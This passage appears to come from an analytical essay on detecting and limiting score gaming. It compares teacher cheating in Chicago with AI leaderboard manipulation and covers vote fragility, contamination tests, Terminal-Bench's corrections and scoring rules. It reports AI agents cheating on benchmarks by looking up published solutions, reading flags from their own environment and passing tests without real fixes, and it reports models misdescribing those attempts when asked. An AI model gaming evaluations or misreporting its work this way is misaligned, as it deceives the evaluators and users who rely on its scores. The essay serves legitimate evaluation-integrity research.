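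Even severe baseline inflation would be hard to recognise from a fall in one teacher's score. Chetty and colleagues estimate that a mathematics teacher one standard deviation above average raises pupils' scores by about 0.14 standard deviations. If about 30% of the variation in teachers' yearly scores persists, as in Florida's elementary schools, year-to-year changes in a teacher's score have a standard deviation of about 0.30. A class with scores as inflated as those in Atlanta's flagged classrooms would lower the next teacher's score by about 0.35. Roughly one teacher in eight would have a fall at least that large without any inflation. This is a crude calculation with numbers from three places, but the true share would have to be many times smaller for such a fall to be strong evidence that a teacher had inherited inflated scores.

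### What fragile rankings say about gaming

Leaderboards built on votes have more data than a single classroom, but their leading models are so close that small changes can reorder them. In a May 2026 study, Oyarhoseini and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would put a different entrant in first place. They estimated how much the gap between two entrants would change if each contest counted slightly less. Then they deleted or reversed the most influential contests and recalculated the ranking exactly. Five of their seven data sets compare AI models, and the other two contain basketball and tennis results.

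| Data set | Contests | Reversals needed | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 57,477 | 3 (0.01%) | 5 (0.01%) |
| Arena contests judged by AI | 49,938 | 6 (0.01%) | 9 (0.02%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 25 (0.08%) | 50 (0.17%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 12 (0.11%) | 179 (1.70%) |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 46 (1.37%) | 92 (2.74%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 15 (0.01%) | 24 (0.02%) |
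| ATP tennis | 278 | 3 (1.08%) | 6 (2.16%) |

They say in summary that changing fewer than 1% of comparisons substantially affects the rankings in all seven. That is a little too strong for first place, because changing it took more than 1% of comparisons in MT-Bench and tennis. Lower places were often easier to change. For example, deleting two Arena votes was enough to swap the models in 22nd and 23rd place.

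The ranking as a whole is much more stable. Reversing 30 well-chosen Arena votes produced a ranking that still had a Kendall's tau correlation of about 0.985 with the original (identical rankings score 1). With 64 models, this means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order. Changing 30 votes at random had almost no effect.

Fragility of this kind mostly measures how close two entrants are, not whether the leader's advantage is luck. Suppose A beats B by 501,500 votes to 498,500. Two equally good models would produce a lead at least that large only about once in 370 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Yet deleting 3,001 of A's wins, or 0.3% of the votes, puts B ahead. Now suppose A beats B by 6 votes to 4. This ranking is less fragile, because someone would have to delete three votes, or 30%, to put B ahead. But it is also far less likely to be right, because equally good models produce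 a lead at least that large three times out of four.

Fragility isn't evidence of gaming either. Reversing 15 games out of 109,892 would change the top basketball team, and nobody would conclude from this that teams had fixed their matches. Huang and colleagues stress that their own version of the check, which deletes votes, doesn't assume that anyone acted dishonestly. (A leaderboard can also pass their check and still be fragile. They confirm every reversal by recalculating the scores, but their search may overlook some.)

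An evaluator can learn from a ranking's fragility how little a well-informed attacker would need to do to change it. In another experiment, Oyarhoseini and colleagues let a simulated attacker see a stream of contests and choose the result of each, or discard it. Moving a chosen model across a ranking boundary took about 74 such choices on average, compared with 92 for an earlier method of attack. A real attacker would usually have less control.

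A stricter test required the overtaking model's entire confidence interval to lie above the other model's. Meeting it took about 13 times as many changes on average. In the Arena votes, swapping 22nd and 23rd place took 19 deletions instead of two. That is still very few, so publishing intervals shows the uncertainty due to chance but doesn't protect a ranking against someone who can pick which votes to change.

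Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that evaluators treat a fragile result as a reason to report cautiously, collect more data or delay an update. This seems right, and when two models are close, an auditor should also ask for more evidence before attributing their order to gaming by a third, because many harmless causes could have produced it.

### Attributing a change in rank to one entrant

An auditor who suspects a particular model can compare the effect of removing it with the effect of losing the same amount of data at random. On a vote leaderboard, the steps are these:

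1. Fix the data and the scoring code. Rank only the other models against each other throughout.
2. Calculate an interval for each rank. Draw votes at random from the full set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, and recalculate the ranking. Do this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of a model's ranks is its interval.
3. Remove the suspected model with all its votes and record how far each other model moves.
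4. Put it back, remove the same number of votes at random and record the movements again. Do this at least 1,000 times.
5. Attribute to the suspected model only the movement that goes beyond the range in step 4.

The votes removed at random should resemble the suspected model's votes. If most of that model's votes came from the past month or from programmers, the randomly removed votes should have the same mix. Otherwise the auditor may attribute a shift in scores to the model when it came from a change in the mix of questions.

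The number of random removals also matters. With only five, as in the single-model test by Fleisig and colleagues, removing a model with no special effect would still have a larger effect than all five about one time in six. With 1,000, the chance falls to about one in 1,001.

Suppose a leaderboard has 60,000 votes on six honest models, A to F, and a suspected model, G. The auditor removes the 9,000 votes that involve G. Separately, the auditor removes the same number of random votes from the full set, and repeats this 1,000 times.

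| Model | Rank with G's votes | Rank without G's votes | Middle 95% of ranks after random removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2–3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2–4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3–5 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 4–6 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 5–6 |

Without G's votes, E rises from fifth place to second. Random removals seldom lift it above fourth, so the auditor can attribute two of the three places to G, but the third could be chance. B, C and D each drop one place because E passes them. Drops of that size are common in the random removals, so the table is poor evidence that G had raised the rank of any one of them.

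The intervals from step 2 show how certain the published ranks were to begin with. If D's interval is 2 to 5 and E's is 3 to 6, nobody could be sure which was better even before anyone suspected G, and a complaint that E lost one place to D would have little basis.

If an auditor checks many models at once, about one in twenty will land outside its 95% range even if G has no special effect. In a table of 60, that is about three models. The auditor can account for this by recording the largest movement of *any* model in each random removal. If no model moved more than two places in 990 of the 1,000 runs, E's move of three places is hard to explain by chance.

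So far the auditor has shown only that G's presence affects the ranking, and an honest model can also move others when it enters or leaves. To isolate the effect of gaming, the auditor needs results from a clean version of G. Suppose the evaluator collects 9,000 new votes on a clean version, with the same opponents as before, and E then ranks third. An honest G would have moved E down one place, from second to third, and the gaming moved it down two more, from third to fifth. The new votes are also subject to chance, so the auditor should redraw both sets of votes many times and see how often E ranks higher with the clean version.

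If no clean version exists, the auditor can lower G's results by several plausible amounts and report the range of outcomes. This is worth doing even when removing G changes nothing, because removal can miss a reversal, as it did in the earlier example with 100 votes per pair.

The random-removal test is weak when the model suspected of gaming accounts for much of the data. One model in MT-Bench took part in 30% of the contests, and deleting that many at random could change the other models' scores substantially. If removing the suspected model changes their scores by an amount within that wide range, the result doesn't rule out gaming.

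Benchmarks with fixed questions need a slightly different test. Deleting G from a table of win rates doesn't delete any other model's answers, so the auditor has no loss of data to imitate. Chance enters through the choice of questions, so the auditor can redraw the questions at random, using the same draw for every model. For each draw, the auditor calculates the win rates with G's reported answers and again with plausible honest ones. The middle 95% of the differences is an interval for the effect of the gaming.

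### Why more data doesn't remove distortion

Quadrupling the number of votes roughly halves the sampling error. It does nothing about a gamed opponent if the new votes include the same gaming. In the example with 100 votes per pair, A led B by about 14 points on the Elo scale when G was honest and trailed by about 9 after G's gaming. With the same percentages and more votes, the result is this:

| Votes per pair | A's lead over B after the gaming | Approximate 95% margin |
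|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9 | ±56 |
| 10,000 | −9 | ±6 |
| 1,000,000 | −9 | ±0.6 |

With 100 votes per pair, the interval runs from −65 to +47. It includes the honest lead of 14 points, and a careful reader would conclude that either model could be ahead. With 10,000 votes per pair, the interval runs from −15 to −3. The honest lead is well outside it, and the evaluator would confidently conclude that B is better. The margin of error covers only random variation in which votes came in, so more votes narrow the interval around the distorted value.

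Extra data do help if gaming has not distorted them. Suppose a teacher falls 6.3 points short because one class arrived with inflated scores. Averaging that year with two normal ones reduces the shortfall to 2.1 points. But if the teacher in the grade below cheats every year, the three-year average is still 6.3 points too low, and a district that trusts three-year averages more than single-year results will be more likely to act on it.

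## Finding the inflated scores

More data can't fix a ranking that still includes gamed results, so someone has to find those results first. The best-tested method comes from Chicago, where two economists used answer records to identify suspicious classrooms and the school district then retested the pupils.

### Two signals in Chicago's answer records

*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) studied pupils in grades 3 to 7 who took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam, between 1993 and 2000. Its data included every pupil's answer to every question, for more than 40,000 classroom-years.

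Their first signal was a large gain followed by a small gain or a fall. Points that a teacher adds to an answer sheet don't help the pupils a year later, unless the next teacher cheats too. Jacob and Levitt ranked the classrooms by average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and combined two years:

score swing = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils' gain next year)²

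A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71, out of a possible 2. A class with an excellent teacher that ranks 0.95 and then 0.50 would get only 1.15. The drop that signals cheating also lowers the next teacher's value-added score, so the inflated baseline has already harmed that score by the time the signal is available.

The second signal was an unusual pattern of answers, which they measured in four ways:

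- how unlikely the oddest block of identical answers in the class was, given how similar pupils usually answered
- how alike the pupils' answers were over the whole test
- whether the likeness was concentrated on a few questions
- whether pupils missed easy questions and got hard ones right more often than others with the same total

In one classroom suspected of cheating, a large group of pupils gave the same string of answers in the middle of the test. The class had gained 1.7 grade levels in a year, compared with a normal gain of one, and its average fell the following year.

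Either signal alone would flag many honest teachers. A class may answer alike because it spent months on fractions, and its scores may jump because last year's test fell on a bad day. But in honest classrooms the two signals are only weakly related. Across most of the range, classes with odder answers were only slightly more likely to have extreme score swings, but the likelihood rose sharply among the classes with the oddest answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the trend from the middle of the range to the top and attributed the excess above it to cheating.

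On this basis they estimated that 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms cheated on at least one of four tests each year, depending on the cutoffs. This estimate is more reliable than any list of which classrooms cheated. At the strictest cutoffs, a classroom had to be in the top 5% on both signals. If the signals were unrelated, 0.25% of results would pass both by chance, and a little over 1% did, so perhaps a fifth of the classrooms on even the strictest list were there by chance.

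The method also missed many cases of cheating. When Jacob and Levitt altered real records to imitate cheating, it caught only 4% of cases in which they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught fewer than 60%. Scores swing so much in ordinary years that a weak class with a moderate boost looks normal. But when they simulated a good teacher who raised the scores of half the class by six questions, the method wrongly flagged cheating only 2% of the time.

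### What the retests found

In spring 2002 the head of Chicago's schools, Arne Duncan, invited the two economists to choose classrooms for a retest. District staff gave a different version of the exam three to four weeks after the original and guarded the answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, report the results for 117 classrooms. The table gives their reading results, in points on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 a year. (The random group mixes reading and mathematics because it was so small.)

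| Classrooms | Gain on original test | Change on retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, odd answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Odd answers only | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

On the retest a few weeks later, scores in the most suspect classrooms fell by more than a normal year's progress. Pupils had no reason to try hard on the retest, which didn't count, but the two control groups kept nearly all their gains, so lack of effort can't explain much of the drop. The district opened investigations into 29 classrooms. According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, the district eventually fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals.

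Jacob and Levitt compiled the 2002 list before the next year's scores existed, so they had to select classrooms partly on that year's gain alone. They point out that the classrooms flagged by mistake will then mostly be ones with large real gains. In mathematics, the prime suspects still had a gain of 19.3 points after the retest, above the city average of 16.9. An AI auditor who starts with the models that improved most will likewise tend to flag honest entrants that made large real gains.

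Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong predicted a lower score on the retest much better than the other three answer patterns did. Someone evaluating AI models who has results for each question could run the same check by comparing a model's answers with those of other models that have the same total score.

### What erasures can't prove

Jacob and Levitt never saw the physical answer sheets. An analyst who has the sheets can also look for erasure marks, count the changes from wrong to right, and compare the class with others. At Stratfield Elementary in Connecticut, the test publisher found in 1996 that the erasure rate was up to five times that of other schools in the district, and that 89% of the erasures went from wrong to right. Scores fell significantly when the pupils took the test again.

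An erasure on an answer sheet doesn't show who made it. A pupil who checks the work carefully leaves the same marks as a teacher who changes it afterwards, or as a pupil whose teacher has just pointed at a wrong answer. Staff in Chicago also handled the sheets for an innocent reason, routinely erasing stray marks and darkening faint answers before sending them in. The flags at Barnard Elementary in Washington were ambiguous for the same reason.

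A low count doesn't clear anyone either. A teacher who fills in questions that pupils left blank has nothing to erase, and Jacob and Levitt found many classes in which almost every pupil ended the test with the same long run of one letter. (They left this out of their estimate, since a teacher could say the class had learned to guess that way.)

Chance is also a problem when an evaluator checks many classes. If only one honest class in a thousand exceeds the evaluator's limit, a state with 50,000 classes will still flag about 50 honest ones. At Stratfield, the retest was much better evidence than the erasures because it measured what the pupils could do.

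### New questions and memorised ones

The AI version of a retest is to give the model questions it can't have seen. Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, has a public set of tasks and a private set from commercial software. Morph, a vendor of AI coding tools, reported in September 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both, with 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the private one.

That gap of 10 points is weak evidence of gaming, because the private tasks may simply be harder. The auditor should compare it with other models' gaps. If most models drop about 10 points and one drops 25, the additional 15 need an explanation. This comparison fails if most models were trained on the public tasks, because a model that wasn't would then have an unusually small drop.

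The number of questions limits what such a test can find. Suppose a model would get about half the questions right without training on them, and training on the published ones has raised its score on those by 9 points. With 400 published and 400 equally hard new questions, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of models that haven't trained on the published questions would catch about 80% of such inflated scores. With 100 of each, it would catch only 36%. The test also can't detect that a developer tuned a model to the benchmark's format if the new questions share that format.

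When no new questions exist, the auditor can test for memorization directly. A common test compares how confidently a model produces benchmark text with how confidently it produces similar text it hasn't seen. These tests have become less dependable as developers have added more training after the first stage. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found existing methods close to random guessing when the model had met the test items during reinforcement learning. Its own method did up to 30% better on a standard measure of detection. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues tried ten methods on models they had contaminated themselves. The contamination raised one model's scores by an average of 8.8 points, and they found that detection could drop to near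 chance.

A positive result is therefore worth following up, but a negative one does not rule out gaming. The experiments with Qwen2.5 produced much clearer evidence by giving the model part of a question to complete, though this method too can only reveal items that the model can complete.

Ganhotra argues that no coding leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail, which should include checks for leaked items and a second score on any cleaner subset of the test. The second score seems especially useful because it shows readers how far a model's score drops without relying on anyone's account of its training data.

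### Reading what agents did

Agents are AI models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line. They can cheat on a question that nobody trained them on by looking up the answer during the test. The evaluator can catch this because the transcript records each command.

In July 2026, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode published *Every Model Cheats*, an audit of such transcripts. They gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string called a flag. Each model attempted each task three times, once with no warning about cheating, once with a plain instruction not to cheat, and once with a stern instruction that threatened failure. The researchers audited all 1,518 transcripts.

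When the models were given no warning, 78 of the 210 passes (37%) involved cheating, mostly by searching the web for published solutions or looking for the flag in the agent's own test environment. Nobody had told the models not to search, but the downloaded answers still raised their scores without showing the skill being tested.

Four of the strongest models had almost the same number of passes in the first run. Their clean passes, meaning those with no sign of cheating, were very different:

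| Model | Passes, no warning | Clean passes, no warning | Passes, plain warning | Clean passes, plain warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 17 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 19 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 20 |

A leaderboard of raw passes would have ranked Opus 4.8 level with GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 had nearly twice as many clean passes. It would also have ranked Opus 4.8 well above Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had 14 passes, 10 of them clean. For this reason, Kouremetis and colleagues recommend that evaluators report clean passes.

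However, the last column shows that counting only clean passes can understate a model's ability. When told not to cheat, Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20 and from last of the four to first, so it could evidently solve many of the tasks on which it had taken a shortcut. Counting a cheated pass as a failure is a reasonable penalty, but an auditor who wants a realistic honest score for recalculating the table should rerun the task with the shortcut closed.

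In the audit, an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first read each transcript, but it tended to miss signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average task had about 111 messages. The researchers added a program that searched for suspicious commands, but it produced false alarms because a command that reads the flag is legitimate when the agent sends it to the target system and a shortcut when the agent runs it on its own. The judge then reviewed its disagreements with the program, and a person settled those that remained.

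The judge's error rate wasn't measured independently on the paper's own data. The judge was also one of the 22 models being ranked, and it had the second-lowest rate of attempted cheating. Human review makes serious favouritism unlikely, but a judge that isn't on the leaderboard would be a better choice.

Estimates of how common cheating is vary so widely between tests that an auditor can't apply one test's rate to another. Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found successful cheating in 0.3% of their old Cybench transcripts. The comparable share in Dreadnode's run without a warning is 78 of 506 attempts, or 15%, about fifty times as high. Dreadnode tested newer models, gave them web search tools and counted any pass with signs of cheating. CAISI's rates are lower bounds, and its rate on another benchmark, which covers software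 vulnerabilities, was 4.8%.

CAISI had three AI models read each transcript and rate from 1 to 10 how confident they were that it contained cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that it reported only cases with an average rating of at least 5, and that people then checked each reported case of successful cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that o4-mini passed five tasks with code that met the tests without fixing the fault, and found no such cases for the other four models it checked. Such uneven cheating can change the order of the models even when the overall rate is tiny.

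Asking a model whether it cheated can't replace reading the transcript. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that the models described these attempts as wrong less than half the time when researchers asked about them. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the attempt.

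Two other checks don't require interpreting a transcript. An evaluator can block the shortcut and see how the score changes. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes a case where blocking a site that hosted many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%. The evaluator can also include tasks that have no legitimate solution, so that any pass must be a cheat. When researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic did this, some leading models cheated in most cases. If the tasks really are impossible, this check should produce almost no false flags. However, it measures how readily a model cheats, and a model may cheat less when it can solve the task.

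### Comparing the submitted model with the released one

A developer may also submit one version of a model and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. The auditor can give both versions the same questions, or let voters compare them directly. No systematic study seems to have measured how often the submitted and released versions differ.

On a vote leaderboard, small differences take many votes to detect. If the submitted version is 30 Elo points stronger, it should win about 54% of direct contests. The auditor would need roughly 1,000 contests to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, far more than most pairs of models on Arena have.

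An agent's score can depend more on the software around the model than on the model's version. *Benchmarks as Software*, a study of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, found that switching agent programs while keeping the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap. An auditor who reruns a released model with different software or a tighter time limit could therefore accuse an honest developer of submitting a special version. Closed models are even harder to audit because the developer runs both the submitted and released versions and can change either without notice.

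### How Terminal-Bench corrected its leaderboard

Terminal-Bench is also the best-documented case of an AI leaderboard whose maintainers corrected its results after finding gaming. It scores agents on tasks such as repairing software or configuring a computer.

In the first episode, OB-1, an agent from OpenBlock Labs, had run with altered time limits. Terminal-Bench (2025) compared this to giving one student extra time in an exam. The team said it believed OpenBlock had acted in good faith. It replaced the score with a footnote until OpenBlock resubmitted shortly afterwards, and it clarified its rules on time limits.

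Later findings were worse. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* lists three on top of the altered time limits:

- OB-1's program contained encrypted solutions to the tasks. The team removed OB-1, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.
- QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, came with the folders of tests that the benchmark uses to check answers. QuantFlow called it an accident. The team removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.
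- ForgeCode's agent had in several trials downloaded the solution from the internet and copied it into its own instructions. The team changed those trials' scores to zero and left the rest.

Under the new rules, an entry is removed if its submitter altered the benchmark or supplied answers, but it loses only the affected trials if the agent found a loophole by itself. Every passing trial now needs a transcript, which an AI judge reads, and submitters can challenge the judge's findings. The team also promised to publish the judge so that developers can check their entries for accidental problems before submitting them, though dishonest developers can also use it to learn what the judge misses.

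Removing the entries was enough to restore the other agents' ranks, because each agent's Terminal-Bench score doesn't depend on the others' scores. The update doesn't include the rankings from before and after the removal, so it is unknown how many places honest agents had lost.

Community members were able to discover several of the problems only because they had something to inspect. The same was true of SWE-bench, where agents had found later fixes in the software's own history. NIST notes that published transcripts let outsiders assess afterward how much this loophole had affected the leaderboard.

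A suspicious result can also come from a faulty test. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.958. The paper calls the ranking stable, but with 19 agents this correlation corresponds to agents typically moving about one and a half places. No gaming was involved, but an auditor who compared only the two tables could easily have suspected it.

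### The cost of false flags

Suppose 5 of the 100 entrants in a benchmark are gaming it, and a test catches 80% of gamers and wrongly flags 5% of honest entrants. The test flags 4 of the 5 gamers and about 5 of the 95 honest entrants, so a flagged entrant is slightly more likely to be honest than not.

The result depends heavily on how common gaming is:

| Gamers among 100 entrants | Gamers flagged | Honest entrants flagged | Share of flags that are right |
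|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 14% |
| 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 46% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% |

These error rates are fairly optimistic. Chicago's method caught far fewer than 80% of moderate cheats in simulation, and nobody knows the error rates of most AI judges. If the test flags large improvements, the honest entrants it catches will also tend to be the ones that improved most, so an evaluator who acts on flags alone would punish the entrants that a good benchmark should reward.

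A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. If it has the same error rates and the evaluator gives it only to the flagged entrants, it confirms about 3.2 gamers and 0.24 honest entrants, so 93% of the remaining flags are correct. However, the two tests together miss 1.8 of the 5 gamers. The second test adds much less if the same innocent cause, such as an unusually hard set of new questions, affects the results of both.

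How sure the evaluator needs to be depends on what it does next. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as leaving a gamer alone, it should accuse only when it is at least 90% sure. A single flag makes gaming only 46% likely, while two independent flags raise the probability to just over 90%. An inquiry harms an honest entrant much less than an accusation does, so one flag is reason enough to ask for transcripts or run new questions.

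In the meantime, the evaluator can protect other entrants by giving flagged models less weight in their scores. In a table of win rates, it could stop counting the nine flagged models as opponents but still publish those models' own results. The four gamers would then have no direct effect on anyone else's win rate, and the five honest models would not be publicly accused. This is only a stopgap, because leaving out an honest opponent can itself reorder other models, and leaving out a gamed one doesn't always restore the honest order, as in the five-task example. It also doesn't prevent displacement while the gamed score is still in the table.

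## Choosing a scoring rule

Detection misses some gamed scores, and the scoring rule largely determines how much damage these can do. Under a plain average, one model's gaming can't change another model's score, but a developer can reach first place by training on fairly few tasks. Ranking by mean win rate makes first place much harder to reach, but every model that the gamed one overtakes loses points. The common rules protect either first place or the scores of honest models well, but not both.

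### How many tasks a developer must train on to win

Gordienko and colleagues asked how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on for it to rank first. To simulate this, they took real benchmark results, gave one model perfect scores on some of the tasks and looked for the smallest number of tasks that put it first. They repeated this for every model under four scoring rules: the arithmetic mean, the median (a model's middle score), the mean win rate and pairwise majority. To come first under pairwise majority, a model must do at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks.

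The MMLU results use HELM's scores for 22 models in 57 subjects. The BIG-Bench Hard results use scores for 4,507 models on 24 reasoning tasks, taken from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The table gives the median number of tasks needed, first for all models and then for the quarter with the highest average scores.

| Rule | MMLU, all models | BIG-Bench Hard, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter |
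|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 6.5 (11%) | 9 (38%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 9.5 (17%) | 10 (42%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 18 (32%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 21 (37%) | 18 (75%) |

A model can easily cheat its way to the top of a ranking by mean score, because a perfect score on one task can make up for being behind on several others. Suppose the leader averages 80% over MMLU's 57 subjects and a cheating model averages 60%. The cheating model is 57 × 20 = 1,140 points behind. If it scores about 35% in its weakest subjects, it gains about 65 points for each one it raises to 100% by training on the test questions, so 18 subjects are enough to overtake the leader.

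Under mean win rate, the most a model can gain on a task is first place. If the leader beats 95% of its rivals in a typical subject and the cheating model beats 40%, the gap across 57 subjects totals 57 × 55 = 3,135 percentage points. In each subject the cheating model trains on, its own win rate rises by 60 points and the leader's falls by about 5, because the cheating model has passed it. That closes the gap by 65 points a subject, so the cheating model must train on 49 of the 57 subjects to overtake the leader.

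The last two columns matter most in practice, because strong models have the best chance of reaching the top. Under the mean, a typical model in MMLU's top quarter needs only six or seven subjects to get there. Pairwise majority looks better for these models than in the overall figures, since winning takes 18 subjects, not far below the 21 under mean win rate.

Gordienko and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that favour the cheating model. Training on a task always produces a perfect score and never hurts performance on other tasks, and the rivals' scores stay fixed. The real figures should therefore be at least as high as those in the table. But perfect scores help the cheating model more under the mean than under mean win rate or pairwise majority, which ignore margins. If training only lifted the model just above its best rival on each task, the mean would require more tasks, while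 the figures for the other two rules would stay the same. The real difference between the mean and the win rate is therefore probably smaller than 28% against 78%.

The study also assumes that every task takes equal effort to train on. When the researchers counted test questions instead, the typical cheat on MMLU needed to train on 16% of the questions under the mean and 60% under mean win rate, so the conclusion didn't depend on that assumption.

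Finding the cheapest set of tasks is provably NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This gives an evaluator little protection, because an ordinary laptop solved the problem for every model on both benchmarks, and ran the statistical tests, in about two hours.

A larger limitation is that the study counts only how many subjects a developer must train on to come first, and a developer who falls short can still change the order of other models. A developer who trains on 16 MMLU subjects, the typical number needed under the mean, probably won't come first under mean win rate. But a rival that its model newly overtakes in all 16 subjects loses 16/57 × 1/21, or about 1.3 percentage points of mean win rate, while a rival that was already behind it in half of them loses only about 0.7. If the first rival led the second by less than the difference, the two honest models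 change places. Under the mean, both would keep their scores and their order, though the cheating model could pass them.

### The case for relative scoring

An evaluator who gives up relative scores loses some advantages. Relative scores can combine metrics that have no common unit, which is why HELM Lite used them. They also cancel out problems that affect every AI agent equally. If a slow server lowers every score on a test by 10 points, an agent that would have scored 65 misses a pass mark of 60, but its rank stays the same.

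The fullest argument for relative scoring comes from the economics of teachers' pay. Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, proposed a bonus that works like this:

1. The school authority compares each pupil with all the others who began the year at the same level in similar classes.
2. At the end of the year, every pupil takes a test and gets a percentile within that group.
3. The authority adds up the percentiles of each teacher's pupils and pays a bonus in proportion to the total.

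A pupil at the 50th percentile did at least as well as half of the comparable pupils, so the teacher gets credit for beating half of the teachers who taught such pupils. The bonus is in effect a prize for each teacher beaten.

The right prize depends on how much effort improves the chance of winning. Suppose two teachers work equally hard, and an extra hour of teaching is worth $5 to a pupil and raises the chance of winning that pupil's contest by half a percentage point. With a prize of $1,000, the extra hour earns the teacher 0.005 × $1,000 = $5 on average, which is what it is worth to the pupil. In general the prize is *R*/*h*(0), where *R* is the value of the extra teaching and *h*(0) is the rate at which it raises the chance of winning when both teachers make the same effort. If each teacher competes against many others, the authority divides the prize by the number of opponents, which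 turns the wins into a percentile.

This scheme needs only ranks, so this year's scores don't have to be on the same scale as last year's. Fixed targets require a common scale, which test makers usually achieve by repeating some questions or formats. Teachers then drill their pupils on what they expect to come up again. Barlevy and Neal mention teachers in Arizona who set only mathematics story problems in a format used on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. An authority that uses only ranks can write a completely new test every year, so this kind of drilling is no longer worthwhile.

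The same argument applies to AI. An evaluator who ranks models can use new questions, which no developer can have trained on, without knowing whether they are harder than the old ones. Relative scoring can therefore prevent developers from training on the test questions, while leaving honest entrants more exposed to other forms of gaming.

Field trials give mixed support for the scheme. *Pay by Design* reports a randomised trial in 216 schools in western China, where teachers paid by percentile outperformed those paid by their class's average score or average gain. *Teaching to the Tails* found that only percentile pay significantly raised average achievement. In Tanzania, however, simpler rewards for reaching fixed levels worked at least as well. That trial covered 180 schools, according to the East African organisation Twaweza, with 60 for each scheme and 60 with neither. *Designing Effective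 Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) reports that both schemes improved test scores. These trials measured how much pupils learned but did not measure how often anyone cheated or who suffered from it.

Barlevy and Neal say that their scheme does not address outright cheating. It also would not protect a teacher whose pupils arrive with scores that someone else inflated, because it would compare those pupils with others who really did start at the higher level.

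The scheme also relies on large groups. In a group of 1,000 pupils, one altered answer sheet lowers another pupil's percentile by at most 0.1 points. Among 22 models, a gamed model lowers the win rate of each rival it passes by 4.8 points on that task. Barlevy and Neal expect percentile pay to work best across whole states or very large districts, and no AI leaderboard has a comparable number of independent entrants.

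Their most useful advice for AI evaluators may be to separate rewarding performance from tracking progress, since a single score is often used for both. They would reward teachers based on ranks on tests that keep changing, and track progress over time with a second, no-stakes test given to random samples of schools. An AI evaluator could similarly rank models on fresh questions and keep a fixed private test to see whether models in general are improving. Developers would have less reason to game the private test if it didn't affect their rank.

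### Averages and medians

The arithmetic mean is the simplest choice for protecting honest models from the effects of other models' gaming. It needs scores on comparable scales with a fixed minimum and maximum, as on HELM Capabilities, and every model should take the same tasks.

The easiest way to game a mean also leaves an odd pattern in the subject scores. In the example where the cheat trained on 18 subjects, it scores 100% in those 18 and averages about 72% in the other 39. Anyone who saw the subject scores would ask why, so an evaluator who uses the mean should publish them. A more careful developer could stop at 90% in each subject, but would then have to train on 21 subjects instead of 18.

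A model's median score also doesn't depend on other entrants. The median limits how much a perfect score on one task can help, because a task counts only by being above or below the middle. On MMLU, using the median raised the typical number of subjects needed from 16 to 23, but on BIG-Bench Hard it lowered the number of tasks from 13 to 12. The median also leaves out a lot of information. With 57 subjects, a model could score zero in its 28 weakest without changing its median, which a buyer would surely want to know. For most benchmarks, the mean with published task scores seems better than the median.

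### Pairwise majority

Pairwise majority has some of the benefits of both approaches. It uses only how models rank on each task, so the tasks can have different metrics, and the result between two models doesn't depend on any other model. An evaluator can also compare two models on any tasks both have taken.

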